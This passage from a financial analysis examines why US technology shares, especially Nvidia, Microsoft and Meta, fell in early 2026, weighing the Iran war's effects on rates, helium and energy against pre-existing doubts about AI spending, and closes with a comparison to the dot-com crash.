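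Government bond yields rose with these expectations. The ten-year yield, which influences mortgages and many other loans, went from 3.97% before the war to as high as 4.43% on 26 March. Part of that rise reversed a fall in February, when fear that AI would disrupt established businesses pushed interest rates down. In mid-March the ten-year yield was still close to its level at the Fed's January meeting.

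### Why higher rates hurt growth shares most

The earlier formula for the multiple gives the value of a share when multiplied by next year's cash flow:

value = cash flow / (discount rate − growth)

Suppose that cash flow is $1 a share and investors raise their discount rate from 8% to 8.5%, an increase close to the change in the ten-year yield.

| Yearly growth | Value at 8% | Value at 8.5% | Fall | Share of value from cash after year ten (at 8%) |
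|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $33.33 | $28.57 | 14% | 75% |
| 2% | $16.67 | $15.38 | 8% | 56% |

The difference arises because a faster-growing company earns more of its money in the distant future, as the last column shows. A higher rate reduces the value of those later earnings most, because the extra half point compounds every year.

This example exaggerates what happened in March because it assumes that rates stay higher forever, while a ten-year yield covers only ten years. If the discount rate is half a point higher for ten years and then returns to 8%, the faster-growing company loses 4.0% of its value and the slower one 3.5%. This removes most of the loss and most of the difference between the two companies. Traders did expect the shock to fade. The price of oil for later delivery rose much less than the price for immediate delivery, and measures of expected inflation more than a year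 ahead barely moved.

Inflation also raises the cash flows. If it adds half a point to the discount rate and the company can raise its prices enough to add half a point to growth, the value in the formula stays the same. The value falls if the real rate (the rate after inflation) rises, or if investors demand a higher extra return for taking risk. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for April attributed the rise in the two-year yield since the war began to higher expected inflation, partly offset by a lower real rate. For the ten-year yield, expected inflation had risen much less and risk premiums had gone up. Higher risk premiums therefore explain the pressure on technology shares better than inflation alone.

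The formula also fails for a company growing faster than the discount rate, because it gives a negative value. Analysts value a company like Nvidia by forecasting several years of fast growth and applying the formula only to the slower years that follow, so their valuation depends heavily on when they expect the fast growth to end.

The technology sector's forward P/E fell by more than a third, from 32 in late October to 20 on 27 March, according to *US tech stocks struggle for safe haven appeal in Iran market fallout* (Krauskopf, 2026). Half a point on interest rates cannot explain a fall of that size, since even the exaggerated estimate of its effect is only 14%. Shares and yields also did not always move in opposite directions. After the United States and Iran later announced a memorandum of understanding, oil became cheaper while bond yields and American shares both rose, according to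 the Federal Reserve.

### Energy costs, helium and Taiwan

The war could also have hurt AI companies by raising electricity prices. Shawn Kim of Morgan Stanley warned of higher operating costs for data centres, according to *Iran war choke-points begin to cast doubt on global chip supply*, a Bloomberg article from 16 March carried by the Daily Herald. A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so each extra cent per kilowatt-hour costs it about $88 million. That is modest compared with the $35 billion that Bernstein estimated it would cost to build such a site.

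A shortage of helium was a more serious threat. Chip factories blow the gas over the back of each silicon wafer to keep its temperature steady while they etch circuits into it, and they have no practical substitute. Qatar produces about a third of the world's helium as a by-product of natural gas. It stopped production on 2 March, and Iranian strikes on 18 and 19 March did damage that would cut its yearly helium exports by 14%, according to *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (Chan, 2026). Helium is hard to stockpile because its special containers keep it cold for only 35 to 48 days, and about 200 of them were stuck in the Middle East.

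Taiwan bought 86% of its helium from Qatar in 2025, according to *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026). TSMC, which makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, is based there. But TSMC had expanded its helium recycling after earlier shortages, and Taiwanese recovery rates reached 80% to 90%. A factory that recovers that much buys only 10% to 20% of the helium it uses, so losing Qatar's supply would leave it short of 9% to 17% of what it uses, which it could seek from the United States or Canada.

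Chipmakers could also outbid most other buyers, because helium is a tiny part of the cost of an advanced chip. The spot price of helium doubled in March, but spot sales normally make up only about 2% of the market. Smaller firms that made cheaper chips had more trouble, since many had no recycling equipment and their profit margins were lower.

Taiwan's electricity supply was the other weak point. The island generated nearly 48% of its power from liquefied natural gas in 2025 and bought a third of that gas from Qatar, so about 16% of its electricity depended on Qatari gas. It kept only about 11 days of gas in reserve, compared with at least 52 days of storage capacity in South Korea. China used the crisis to argue that unification would solve Taiwan's energy shortages.

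Taiwan found replacement cargoes, including some originally bound for Japan and South Korea, but paid heavily for them. The state-owned importer expected to spend about $6.5 billion extra on oil and gas by June or July. Its gas price for power stations rose by almost 42% in April, but the government kept electricity prices down, which largely protected TSMC from the increase. Taiwan had moved much of its energy buying away from the Gulf within two months, according to CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge*.

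Investors do not seem to have expected a disaster. By 16 March TSMC's shares had fallen about 7% since the war began, compared with 6% for shares worldwide. That was a small difference for the company that would have suffered most from a shutdown. On 16 April TSMC reported record quarterly profit, and its finance chief said that it had several helium suppliers and safety stocks, according to AFP (2026). In *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026), Oxford Economics also expected no severe disruption. Nvidia's revenue then grew in each of the next two quarters, which would have been difficult if its suppliers had run short of gas or power.

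### Gulf data centres and Gulf money

Iranian drones hit three Amazon Web Services data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, and disrupted banking and payments, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. Iran also published a list of 29 technology targets that included Nvidia facilities. In an opinion article for Semafor, Ma pointed out that the region had 233 data centres and that operators had moved the affected work elsewhere.

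Future projects mattered more to Nvidia. It had a partnership to supply up to 600,000 GPUs to Humain, a Saudi AI company. With 72 GPUs per rack and Bernstein's figure of $3.4 million of computing hardware per rack, the full 600,000 would come to about $28 billion, or 13% of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue, though deliveries would have taken several years. A delay would have hurt Nvidia but would not have changed its prospects much, especially as the hyperscalers wanted more chips than they could get.

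Investors also feared that Gulf governments would need their money at home. Their sovereign wealth funds, which invest state savings, had backed many American AI projects. A Gulf official told Mills, Uppal and Maccioni of Reuters that three of the region's four biggest economies were reviewing their investments and might withdraw some pledges.

Despite fears of a pullback, the five biggest spenders among the Gulf funds invested almost $26 billion from March to May, a faster pace than their average over the five years before the war, according to Hancock (2026), in *The U.S. and Europe feared the Iran conflict would curtail the Gulf’s*. Only Qatar's fund slowed down. The total covers every industry, so some AI projects may still have lost funding they were counting on. Saudi Arabia's fund also planned to concentrate on its own country.

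### Why neither technology shares nor bonds gave shelter

In the first month of the war, the technology sector of the S&P 500 fell nearly 8%, about the same as the whole index, and Meta and Alphabet fell much further. In earlier scares, many investors had treated the largest technology companies as a refuge because they had strong profits, little debt and customers who kept paying in bad times.

Rising yields were only one reason technology shares fell. Data-centre spending had also made the companies a less safe investment, since a company that spends nearly all its cash on a new and uncertain business has less to fall back on. Meta and Alphabet had just lost the social-media case, and some investors were selling shares that had done well to raise cash.

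Government bonds often rise when shares fall, because a weak economy leads investors to expect rate cuts, and existing bonds with higher interest payments become more valuable. An oil shock can lead investors to sell both shares and bonds, because it hurts company profits and raises inflation. A ten-year bond bought at a yield of 3.97% loses about 3.7% of its price if the yield rises to 4.43%. Someone with 60% in the S&P 500 and 40% in such bonds would have lost about 6.3% in the first month of the war, before interest and dividends. If the bonds had gained 3.7% instead, the loss would have been about 3.3%.

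Longer bonds were even riskier, and by 27 March the thirty-year yield was approaching 5%, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Reels as Iran War Shatters Its Portfolio Defenses* (2026). The dollar rose, partly because America is a net exporter of energy, but that did little for Americans whose savings were already in dollars.

Optimists replied that the war had little bearing on technology companies' earnings. Analysts expected the sector's profits to grow by 43% in 2026, compared with 18.8% for the S&P 500. King Lip of BakerAvenue Wealth Management thought investors would value that growth even more if expensive energy slowed the rest of the economy. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argued on 27 March that the shock was too small to outweigh AI spending and other support for American growth.

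They were mostly right about profits. Oil is a small cost for a company that sells software or designs chips, and hyperscalers' orders did not depend on the price of petrol. Meta and Alphabet were more exposed, because advertisers cut their budgets when consumers spend less, but the OECD still expected the American economy to grow by 2% in 2026. Technology shares fell in March because investors paid a lower multiple of profits, even though the profits themselves were steady. The multiple could also recover quickly, and technology shares rose more than those of any other sector between the Fed's March and April meetings, as a ceasefire took hold and companies reported strong earnings.

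## How a few large companies pulled down the whole index

The S&P 500 fell 4.6% in the first quarter of 2026, or 4.3% with dividends included, mainly because its largest companies did badly. If all its companies had counted equally, it would have gained 0.7%, according to First Trust's *S&P 500 Index in Q1, Broadening Beneath the Surface* (2026).

### How much one company can move the index

The level of the S&P 500 is the total market value of its members divided by a number called the divisor, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Index Mathematics Methodology*. That market value includes only each company's float, the shares available for the public to trade. The divisor reduces trillions of dollars to a figure such as 6,500. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which runs the index, adjusts the divisor when a company joins or leaves so that the change does not move the level.

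A company's weight is its share of the total value. Because the index is a sum, each company's effect on it is simple to calculate:

effect on the index = weight × return

On 26 March Nvidia's shares fell 4.2%. The S&P 500 fell 114.74 points, or 1.7%, to 6,477.16, according to CBA Newsroom's *Wall Street cops biggest fall since Iran conflict as Nasdaq enters correction* (2026). A week earlier Nvidia's weight was 7.12%, according to US500's *S&P 500 Companies By Sector* (2026). Its effect was therefore:

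7.12% × −4.2% = −0.30%

That is about 20 points, or 17% of the day's fall. Stock Analysis' *Vanguard 500 Index Fund Admiral Shares (VFIAX)* (2026) gives Nvidia a slightly higher weight, 7.58% of Vanguard's S&P 500 fund that spring, which would make its effect −0.32%. With either weight, Nvidia caused less than a fifth of the loss, whereas it had caused most of the smaller fall on 26 February.

A smaller company can lower the index almost as much as a larger one if its shares fall further. Meta made up 2.55% of the index, little more than a third of Nvidia's weight, but its 8% drop on 26 March took 0.20% off the index.

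Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon together lost $503 billion of market value that day, according to *$500B Wiped From Big Tech In One Day* (Malik, 2026). By comparison, a 1.7% fall in a broader index of 759 large American companies, worth $58.9 trillion at the end of March (MSCI, 2026), would be about $1 trillion. The five companies made up about a quarter of the S&P 500 but accounted for roughly half of the loss. The other companies in the S&P 500 still fell by a little over 1% on average, although Apple rose.

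### Why the index had become so concentrated

The Magnificent Seven made up 33.3% of the S&P 500 at the end of the quarter. Someone with $1,000 in an ordinary S&P 500 fund had about $333 in those seven companies, compared with about $14 in an equal-weight fund.

The index weights companies by market value, so when a company's shares rise faster than the rest, its weight grows and later changes in its share price move the index more. By mid-2025 the ten largest companies made up almost 40% of the index, the most since the mid-1960s, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices.

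The S&P 500 had also come to offer Nasdaq-100 investors little diversification, because the same companies dominate both. Over the 12 months to March 2026, the correlation between the two indexes' daily returns reached a record 0.98, according to CME Group. A correlation of 1 would mean they always moved in the same direction and in fixed proportion.

If seven companies that make up a third of the index fall by 12%, the rest have to rise by 6% to keep the index level. That is why Matt Orton of the investment firm Raymond James told Krauskopf that the broader market could hardly stabilize until the big technology shares did. The arithmetic supports this for the index, but most of its companies can still do well while the largest fall.

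### March and the first quarter in figures

The quarterly figures below come from WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 3/31/2026* (2026). The March figures come from S&P Global's *Major US stock indexes fall over 5% in March* (2026), except the one for the Nasdaq Composite, which is from YCharts (2026). The first column is calculated from the other two.

| Index | January and February | March | First quarter |
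|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | +0.5% | −5.1% | −4.6% |
| Nasdaq Composite (technology-heavy) | −2.5% | −4.7% | −7.1% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average (30 large companies) | +1.9% | −5.4% | −3.6% |
| Russell 2000 (smaller companies) | +6.1% | −5.2% | +0.6% |

The indexes moved apart in January and February, then fell by similar amounts in March. Of the four indexes, the Nasdaq Composite had the worst quarter but fell the least in March.

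Sen and Zhen (2026) gave the Nasdaq-100's quarterly loss as 4.87%. That is probably the loss for March alone, since it is close to the Nasdaq Composite's loss for the month and far from the Composite's loss for the quarter.

A rally on the last day of the quarter greatly reduced the S&P 500's loss. On 30 March the index closed at 6,343.72, down 7.3% for the year and 9.1% below its record close of 27 January, just short of a correction. The next day it rose 2.9%, its best day since May 2025, on hopes that the war might end. The quarter was still narrowly the worst since 2022. First Trust found that the loss with dividends included matched that of the first quarter of 2025.

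### Which companies did the damage

The seven largest technology-related companies all lost money for their shareholders in the quarter. First Trust calculated how much each one lowered the index.

| Company | Return in the quarter | Effect on the S&P 500, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | −23.3% | −1.40 |
| Nvidia | −6.5% | −0.50 |
| Alphabet | −8.5% | −0.47 |
| Apple | −6.6% | −0.45 |
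| Tesla | −17.3% | −0.37 |
| Amazon | −9.8% | −0.37 |
| Meta | −13.3% | −0.33 |
| The other 493 companies | | −0.45 |

The seven companies caused about 90% of the index's fall that quarter. The four hyperscalers caused 59% of it, and Nvidia another 12%. Microsoft pulled the index down nearly three times as much as Nvidia did, even though Nvidia was the larger company. Nvidia's bear market, measured from October, therefore accounted for a fairly small part of the index's fall.

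A Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives put Microsoft's drag on the index at 107 points with one day of the quarter left. That is 1.6% of the index's level at the start of the year. First Trust's figure for the drag, which includes the rally of 31 March, is 1.40 percentage points, or about 96 points.

Bloomberg also found that the S&P 500 was heading for its worst quarter against its equal-weight version since 2001. A strong rebound in the largest technology companies on the final day may have changed that ranking, but the index still finished the quarter five percentage points behind. About 58% of its members beat it, compared with 30.5% in 2025 and 26.9% in 2023.

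Energy shares had gained 39% by 30 March, the sector's best quarter on record, and all 22 energy companies in the index had risen. This lifted the index only a little because the sector is small. Energy made up only 3.76% of the index on 19 March, after much of the gain, so it probably began the year at a little under 3%. A 39% rise from that starting weight adds about one percentage point to the index, which is less than Microsoft alone subtracted.

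Large companies with heavy AI spending led the index down, but not every share connected with AI fell. SanDisk, a memory maker that had benefited from AI demand, was the best performer in the S&P 500. It gained 167.7% but was so small that it added only 0.09 percentage points to the index's return. Jurrien Timmer of the investment firm Fidelity argued in late March that memory and data-centre shares were holding up well and that the AI boom was continuing.

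Financial companies fell 9.8% in the quarter because of fears about careless private lending, more than technology or consumer discretionary (companies that sell things people can put off buying), which each fell a little over 9%, according to Idzelis and Adinolfi in *A wild first quarter comes to an end*. Technology still pulled the index down more because its weight was about two and a half times that of financials.

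Krauskopf found that the technology sector had lost about as much as the whole index since the war began at the end of February. Shares in other companies also fell heavily, and by 30 March the equal-weight index was 8% below its February record. Most of the gap between large technology companies and the rest must therefore have opened before the war. On 27 February, the day before the first strikes, Scheid (2026) was already linking the gap to unease about an AI bubble in *Market dispersion widens as mega-caps stumble, equal-weight index takes lead*.

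The sector comparison is flawed because the technology figure leaves out the steep wartime losses at Meta and Alphabet. Of the Magnificent Seven, only Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft belong to the official technology sector. Alphabet and Meta count as communication services, and Amazon and Tesla as consumer discretionary.

The same weighting lifts the index when its largest companies recover. The S&P 500 gained 15% in the second quarter, its best quarter since the second quarter of 2020, and very strong semiconductor earnings helped to reassure investors (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 2026).

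### Were investors selling technology to raise cash?

Orton thought the largest technology companies had become "the first and easiest source of cash for investors". Their shares are very liquid, so an investor can sell a lot of them quickly without pushing the price down much. Many holders also had large gains after three good years. Walter Todd of Greenwood Capital suggested that people might have been reducing risk where they had made the most money.

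Both explanations are plausible, but they are analysts' inferences about motives. The available data cover how much cash investors held and which funds they bought or sold, but not why they sold a particular stock such as Microsoft.

Fund managers increased their average cash holding from 3.4% of their portfolios in February to 4.3% in March, the biggest jump since March 2020, according to Ao's report on Bank of America's survey. The managers did not say which shares they had sold to raise the cash.

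Weekly fund data from LSEG Lipper fit the idea for part of the month. In the week to 18 March, investors withdrew $36.1 billion from funds that hold large American companies and put $32.7 billion into money-market funds, which work much like cash. *US equity funds rebound with strongest inflows in four months* (Dogra, 2026) reported that the next week, encouraged by talk of a peace deal, they took $58.0 billion out of money-market funds and put $45.1 billion into large-company funds. The S&P 500 fell 3.4% over the next two sessions.

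Large-company funds also own banks and oil producers, so they are a rough measure of selling in technology. Technology exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares) are a more specific one. Investors withdrew $3.4 billion from them in March, according to Buchbinder's *March Flows*, while funds holding very short-term government debt took in $22.9 billion. But $3.4 billion is tiny beside a sector worth more than $15 trillion. Prices can also fall a long way with little money leaving funds, because every sale needs a buyer and buyers may offer less.

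Hedge fund trading provides evidence against the cash-raising story. Hedge funds often bet on falling prices, many of them by short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. In March they sold global shares at the fastest pace in 13 years, according to Bloomberg's *Hedge Funds Bail From Global Stocks at Fastest Pace in 13 Years* (2026), which used data from Goldman Sachs on its own clients. *Hedge funds bet against U.S. stocks and turn to Europe* (Mackenzie, 2026) reported that technology was among the sectors they sold most in the week before 23 March. Over the whole month, however, they were net buyers of technology, media and telecom shares for the first time in four months, Bloomberg also reported. They were buying back shares to close earlier bets against the sector, not making new bets that prices would rise. At least among Goldman's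 clients, hedge funds did not raise cash from technology shares in March.

### Rotation into energy and industrials

Investors call it rotation when they sell one group of shares to buy another. Early in the year many wanted "HALO" shares, short for "heavy assets, low obsolescence", in companies whose factories, pipelines or machines would be hard to replace with AI. In February, gains in these shares offset some of the losses in technology.

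Energy funds took in more than $26.6 billion in the first quarter, the most since early 2021, and industrial funds were heading for a record, according to EPFR (2026), a firm that tracks fund flows. In the first week of the war, investors withdrew $11.2 billion from growth funds and added $1.65 billion to industrial funds, according to *US Equity Funds See Biggest Outflows In Eight Weeks On Geopolitical Worries*. Dogra reported that industrial funds took in another $1.55 billion in the week to 18 March.

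The data give only totals for each kind of fund, so it is an inference that this money came from technology shares. Moving into industrials also stopped protecting investors. Industrial shares fell 8.5% in March, more than the index, and hedge funds sold them particularly heavily. Energy was the only sector that rose that month.

### Small investors bought less

In earlier falls, small investors had often bought shares as prices dropped, which helped limit losses. Their purchases in March were nearly 50% below the January peak, according to JPMorgan data cited by Wallstreetcn (2026). Wallstreetcn concluded that small investors had switched from buying when prices fell to selling when they rose, and that support for the market was disappearing.

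The measured drop in purchases does not fully support the conclusion. Someone who buys half as much is still buying, and any later month looks weak compared with a peak. Steve Sosnick of the broker Interactive Brokers also saw investors become less willing to buy on slight good news. But on 26 March, according to Malik, users of the investor forum Stocktwits were "extremely bullish" about Meta and Microsoft, though bearish about Nvidia. JPMorgan's figures are a better guide than enthusiastic posts to what small investors did, because they measure purchases.

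## War or AI doubts: what the timing of the fall shows

Investors gave two explanations for the March fall as it happened, and one was the war. On 27 February 2026, the last session before the first strikes, the S&P 500 was only 1.4% below its January record and slightly up for the year, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *S&P 500 Falls 0.87% This Month to 6878.88* (2026). By 30 March it was 9.1% below the record. Mark Hackett of the investment firm Nationwide told Idzelis and Adinolfi the next day that the market was "absolutely locked in on the Iran conflict". The International Monetary Fund (IMF) also said the war had interrupted a rally supported by rising profits and AI spending.

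In the other account, AI shares had been weakening since autumn and the war completed the fall. The Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, said investors began moving out of large American companies in late 2025, partly because of AI spending. Software shares fell almost 30% between October and February (BIS (2026)). Mike Wilson, Morgan Stanley's chief US equity strategist, called the war a "final blow" to shares already in a correction since the autumn, according to Fortune (2026).

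Wilson (2026), in *The Reasons for the Bull Market to Resume*, adds a third cause. He traced the start of the correction to tighter liquidity, or less money available to buy risky assets, and blamed the Federal Reserve for doing too little about it. On 9 March he said the S&P 500 could fall towards 6,300 by early April, and it closed at 6,343.72 on 30 March. The forecast was good but based largely on price patterns, so it is weak evidence about the cause.

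### Splitting the fall at the last close before the war

Nvidia closed at $177.19 on 27 February, 14.4% below its record close of $207.04. By 30 March it had lost a further 6.8%. The two percentages add up to more than the total fall of 20.2% because the second starts from a lower price. Logarithms avoid this problem, since the logarithms of successive price changes do add up:

before the war: ln(177.19 / 207.04) = −0.156

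during the war: ln(165.17 / 177.19) = −0.070

whole fall: −0.156 − 0.070 = −0.226

share before the war: 0.156 / 0.226 = 69%

In dollars, Nvidia lost $29.85 a share before the war and $12.02 during it.

The S&P 500 fell 7.8% between the same two closes, based on the 30 March figure in WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 3/30/2026* (2026). Nvidia therefore lost slightly less than the index in the first month of the war, even though shares as volatile as Nvidia's usually fall further than the index when the whole market drops. Before the war the index was steady, gaining 0.6% between the end of October and 27 February, according to StatMuse. The general fall in share prices is therefore enough to explain Nvidia's wartime loss, but not its loss before the war.

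The same calculation works for Microsoft and Meta, using closing prices from Stock Alarm. Their starting prices, from Fund Library, are 52-week intraday highs, so they are slightly higher than the record closes.

| | High | 27 February | 30 March | Fall before the war | Fall during the war | Share before the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $207.04 | $177.19 | $165.17 | 14.4% | 6.8% | 69% |
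| Microsoft | $555.45 | $392.74 | $358.96 | 29.3% | 8.6% | 79% |
| Meta | $796.25 | $648.18 | $536.38 | 18.6% | 17.2% | 52% |

Starting Nvidia from its intraday record of $212.19 raises its pre-war share to 72%.

Microsoft is the clearest case of a fall that began before the war. It lost 10.0% on 29 January, more than in the first month of fighting. The choice of high from which to measure the fall makes little difference. Roytburg's estimate of a 32% fall from the October peak implies a high of about $525, and 76% of the fall from that level still came before the war.

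Nearly two-thirds of Meta's wartime loss came on 26 and 27 March, just after a court found the company liable in the social-media case. Its shares fell 11.6% over those two sessions, while the S&P 500 fell 3.4%. Meta seems to fit the war account better partly because the split counts all losses after 27 February as wartime losses, including those that had little to do with the war.

### How much depends on the dates

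The 69% figure is exact for the dates chosen, but other reasonable dates produce very different figures. Each row below changes one date in the Nvidia calculation.

| Change | Share of the fall before the dividing date |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Start at the close of 24 October ($186.26) | 42% |
| Divide at 25 February ($195.56) | 25% |
| Divide at 26 February ($184.89) | 50% |
| Divide at 11 March ($186.03) | 47% |
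| End on 31 March ($174.40) | 91% |

Much of Nvidia's pre-war loss came shortly before the war. The two sessions after its February results account for 44% of the whole fall to 30 March. Microsoft and the software companies came much closer to a steady decline since autumn than Nvidia did.

Chipmakers' shares as a group did not begin to fall until March. *High-flying chip stocks bear brunt of Iran war risk-off trade* (Schussler and Hsu, 31 March) reported that a Bloomberg index of semiconductor shares was down more than 13% for the month but still up 10% for the quarter, so it must have risen by about 26% in January and February.

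One explanation is that investors had made large bets on AI shares in February and closed them when the war began. AdviserVoice's *It's not just Iran* (2026) noted that technology hardware and semiconductor shares gained a lot in February and then fell, while software shares did badly and then rose. This explanation fits the memory makers, but Nvidia had fallen 7.3% in February, so its holders had no gains from that month to protect.

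### Did investors expect the war?

Some of the loss before 28 February could have come from fear of a war that had not yet started. On 26 February, the day Nvidia fell 5.5%, crude oil rose as investors watched talks between the United States and Iran, according to *S&P 500, Nasdaq Dragged by Nvidia as Tech Turns Sour* (Schaeffer's Investment Research, 2026). Martijn Rats, a commodities strategist on the same podcast as Wilson that day, estimated that the risk of conflict had already added $7 to $9 to the price of a barrel of Brent, then about $72. But he thought a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz was very unlikely.

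American share prices showed little sign of the same fear. Most shares in the S&P 500 rose on 26 February, and the index fell only 0.4% the next day, when Nvidia fell 4.2%. LPL Research's *Weekly Market Performance* (2026) attributed that week's losses to worries about AI's disruptive effects. Bond yields fell that week, whereas the war later pushed them up. Even if fear of war caused Nvidia's entire loss on 27 February, half of its fall to the March low came before that day.

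### Why Nvidia rose when the war began

Nvidia's shares rose when the war started, whereas they should have fallen if the war was bad for the company. They gained 3.0% on 2 March, the first session after the strikes, and by 11 March they were 5.0% above their pre-war close. They then fell 11.2% over 13 sessions to the low of 30 March, which accounts for all of the net wartime loss.

Supporters of the war account can explain the delay. The S&P 500 fell as much as 1.2% on 2 March but recovered, partly because past conflicts had rarely caused lasting falls, according to AM 920 The Answer's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 3/2/2026* (2026). AdviserVoice argued that investors had wrongly expected a repeat of the 12-day war of 2025, and that a better comparison was the Gulf crisis of 1990, when shares worldwide fell 18% over two months. Tom Essaye, who writes the Sevens Report newsletter,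 thought the war had drawn attention away from worries about AI and led some investors to buy the Magnificent Seven for safety (Essaye, 2026).

By this reasoning, investors sold Nvidia once they realised that oil would stay expensive and that the Fed might raise rates. The dates fit, because traders' expectations for interest rates changed sharply between 17 and 24 March. Nvidia lost 9.2% between its close on 17 March and the low.

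But the dates also fit the explanation that doubts about AI caused the fall. Huang's disappointing $1 trillion forecast came on 16 March and Google's memory-compression announcement on 24 March. Supporters of either explanation can account for a rise followed by a fall by choosing which news mattered.

### 26 March: bad war news and bad AI news together

Looking at single days can sometimes separate causes that are mixed together over a whole month. Nvidia fell 4.2% on 26 March, the day Iran rejected a 15-point American peace plan. American crude rose 4.5% and the ten-year yield rose by 0.09 percentage points to 4.42%, according to *Rising oil, yields, and mega-cap weakness weigh on stocks* (2026). Investors were also reacting to Google's announcement and to the verdict against Meta and Alphabet.

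The equal-weight S&P 500 fell 1.0% that day, which is a reasonable estimate of the war's effect on an average share. If Nvidia was no more sensitive to war news than other companies, the war explains only about a quarter of its fall.

Nvidia was probably more sensitive than that. On 31 March, when news of a possible peace lifted the market, Nvidia rose 1.9 times as much as the S&P 500. At that ratio, the index's 1.7% fall on 26 March would account for a loss of about 3.3%, most of Nvidia's 4.2% fall. This estimate is probably too high, because Meta's legal trouble caused some of the index's fall. The ratio also varied, and was about 1.5 on 23 March, when shares rose after Trump reported productive talks with Iran.

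The war could therefore explain anything from a quarter to four-fifths of Nvidia's loss on 26 March. Losses in other shares do not narrow the range much. AMD fell 7.5%, although Google's method mainly threatened demand for memory, so at least some investors seem to have been selling chip shares in general.

### 31 March: good war news

The last day of March is a cleaner test because the main news was about the war. Iran's president told the European Council's president that his country was "prepared to end the war" in return for guarantees against further attacks. Nvidia rose 5.6%, an index of semiconductor shares rose 6.2% and the S&P 500 rose 2.9%, according to *Stocks surge on ceasefire hopes to end a tough March* (2026).

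Nvidia's stock recovered $9.23 of the $12.02 it had lost since the war began. It ended March 1.6% below its pre-war close, compared with 5.1% for the S&P 500.

Two other events may have contributed to the rise. Nvidia invested $2 billion in Marvell, another chip designer, according to Barchart's *Nvidia Is Fast Approaching Its 20-Day Moving Average. Is a Comeback Brewing?* (2026). The deal was small compared with the increase of more than $200 billion in Nvidia's market value that day, and other chip shares rose just as much. LPL Research also cited end-of-quarter rebalancing, when funds that hold fixed proportions of shares and bonds buy whichever has fallen behind. This may have added to the whole market's gain.

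The rise is good evidence that the war was holding down Nvidia's share price, but not that it did so mainly through interest rates. American crude fell only 1.7% and stayed above $100, and the ten-year yield fell by just 0.03 percentage points. In the earlier example of a company growing at 5% a year, permanently cutting the 8% discount rate by 0.03 points raises the share's value by about 1%. Most of the gain probably came from investors becoming more willing to take risks.

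The war explanation does not fit the market moves on 30 March. The ten-year yield fell by 0.10 percentage points that day, according to *Weekly Wrap*, which should have helped growth shares, yet Nvidia dropped to its low and Micron lost 9.9%. On 27 March Nvidia had fallen 2.2% even though Trump had again postponed his threat to attack Iran's energy infrastructure. Roytburg thought investors had grown tired of Trump's changing statements, so they may not have seen the postponement as good news.

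### When the two causes work together

It is harder to work out how much each of two causes contributed to a fall when each changes the other's effect. In the earlier formula, a discount rate of 9% and growth of 5% gave a multiple of 25.

Suppose doubts about AI lower expected growth to 4.5%. The multiple drops to 22.2, a fall of 11.1%. If a war then raises the discount rate to 9.5%, the multiple drops to 20, a further fall of 10%. If the war comes first, it lowers the multiple by 11.1%, and the doubts then lower it by a further 10%. Whichever cause comes first gets about 53% of the blame, although the two are equally strong.

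That distortion is small compared with the effect of choosing different dates. In this formula, doubt about growth also makes a share slightly less sensitive to interest rates. If the war and the doubts made each other worse, they probably did so through investors' behaviour and the cost of financing data centres.

Yahoo Finance's *Tech Is Doing Everything Right And Getting Left Behind* (2026) described the war as prompting investors who already doubted AI shares to sell them. Citigroup's Jim McCormick told Schussler and Hsu that lasting increases in yields and energy costs would hurt the AI sector itself. The IMF warned in April that a long war could slow AI investment significantly, which would hurt companies that depended on circular financing. In each account, the war made an existing worry about AI more serious, and both contributed to the loss on a given day.

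Nvidia's shares would not have entered a bear market without both the pre-war and wartime falls. The pre-war loss alone was a correction. The wartime loss of 6.8%, if taken from the record close, would have left the shares at about $193, too small a fall to count even as a correction. But Nvidia's own troubles had already brought the shares down to $177.19 before the war. From there, matching the S&P 500's fall until 30 March would have taken them to $163.40, below the bear-market line of $165.63.

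The war cannot have caused losses that came before investors expected it, but doubts about AI could have kept causing losses after it began. Causes other than the war therefore account for at least 69% of the fall, but only if Nvidia's shares would have stayed at $177.19 without the war. If they would have risen in March without it, as they did in the war's first days, the war cost shareholders more than 6.8%, and closing prices cannot show how much more.

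## Comparisons with the dot-com crash

The rapid fall in technology valuations in March 2026 led to comparisons with the dot-com crash of 2000 to 2002, when internet and other technology shares collapsed. In that crash the Nasdaq Composite fell 78% from its record close, and it did not regain that level until 2015. On 27 March 2026 the index was a little over 10% below its October record, so the comparison could only be a warning about what might follow.

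### The telecom boom and Cisco

Much of the money in the dot-com boom went into telecommunications networks. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) traced the start of the building boom in 1997 to changes in technology and regulation, which made the industry's future very hard to forecast. A 1996 law had opened American telephone markets to new competitors, and many borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Engineers were also learning to send far more data through each fibre, so capacity grew much faster than traffic.

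The bust began in 2000. Broadband prices fell sharply and credit dried up. During the shakeout, InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?* put the telecom industry's total debt at $650 billion and its bond defaults so far that year at $14 billion. The hyperscalers' $650 billion matches the debt figure only by coincidence, since it is four companies' capex for one year.

Cisco sold the routers and switches that direct traffic around these networks, so it had much the same role in the internet boom as Nvidia has in the AI boom. Its sales grew by nearly 60% a year between 1995 and 2000. In late March 2000 its shares closed at a record $80.06, making it the world's most valuable company at more than $550 billion, according to Sherwood News' *After a quarter century, Cisco surpasses dot-com bubble closing high*. That price was 222 times Cisco's earnings of $0.36 a share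 for the full fiscal year, which ended four months later, in July.

The amounts below are in billions of dollars. They come from Cisco's annual report (2001) and, for the last row, from the Associated Press' *Cisco Beats Expectations In Fiscal Fourth Quarter* (2002).

| Fiscal year, to July | Sales | Growth | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 12.2 | 43% | 2.0 |
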